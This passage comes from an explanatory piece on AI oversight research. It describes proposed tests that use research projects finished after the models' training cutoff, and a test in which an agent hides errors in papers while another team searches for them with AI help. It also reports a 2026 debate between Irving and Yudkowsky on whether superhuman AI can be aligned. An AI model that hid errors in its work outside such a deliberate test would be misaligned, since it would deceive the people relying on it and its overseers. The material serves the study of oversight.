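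One proposed test would give agents research projects that finished after the models' training data ends. The researchers would know how each project turned out, and the agents could not have memorised the result. In another proposed test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. Both tests would bring oversight experiments closer to the work that matters, but they would still cover only problems that people have solved or errors that somebody planted.

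Researchers also disagree about how hard the underlying problem is. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was probably beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving indicated strong disagreement. Even if a larger version of the present experiments established that a protocol works across many pairings of current models, the two could still disagree about whether its assumptions will hold for a model whose work no person can grade.
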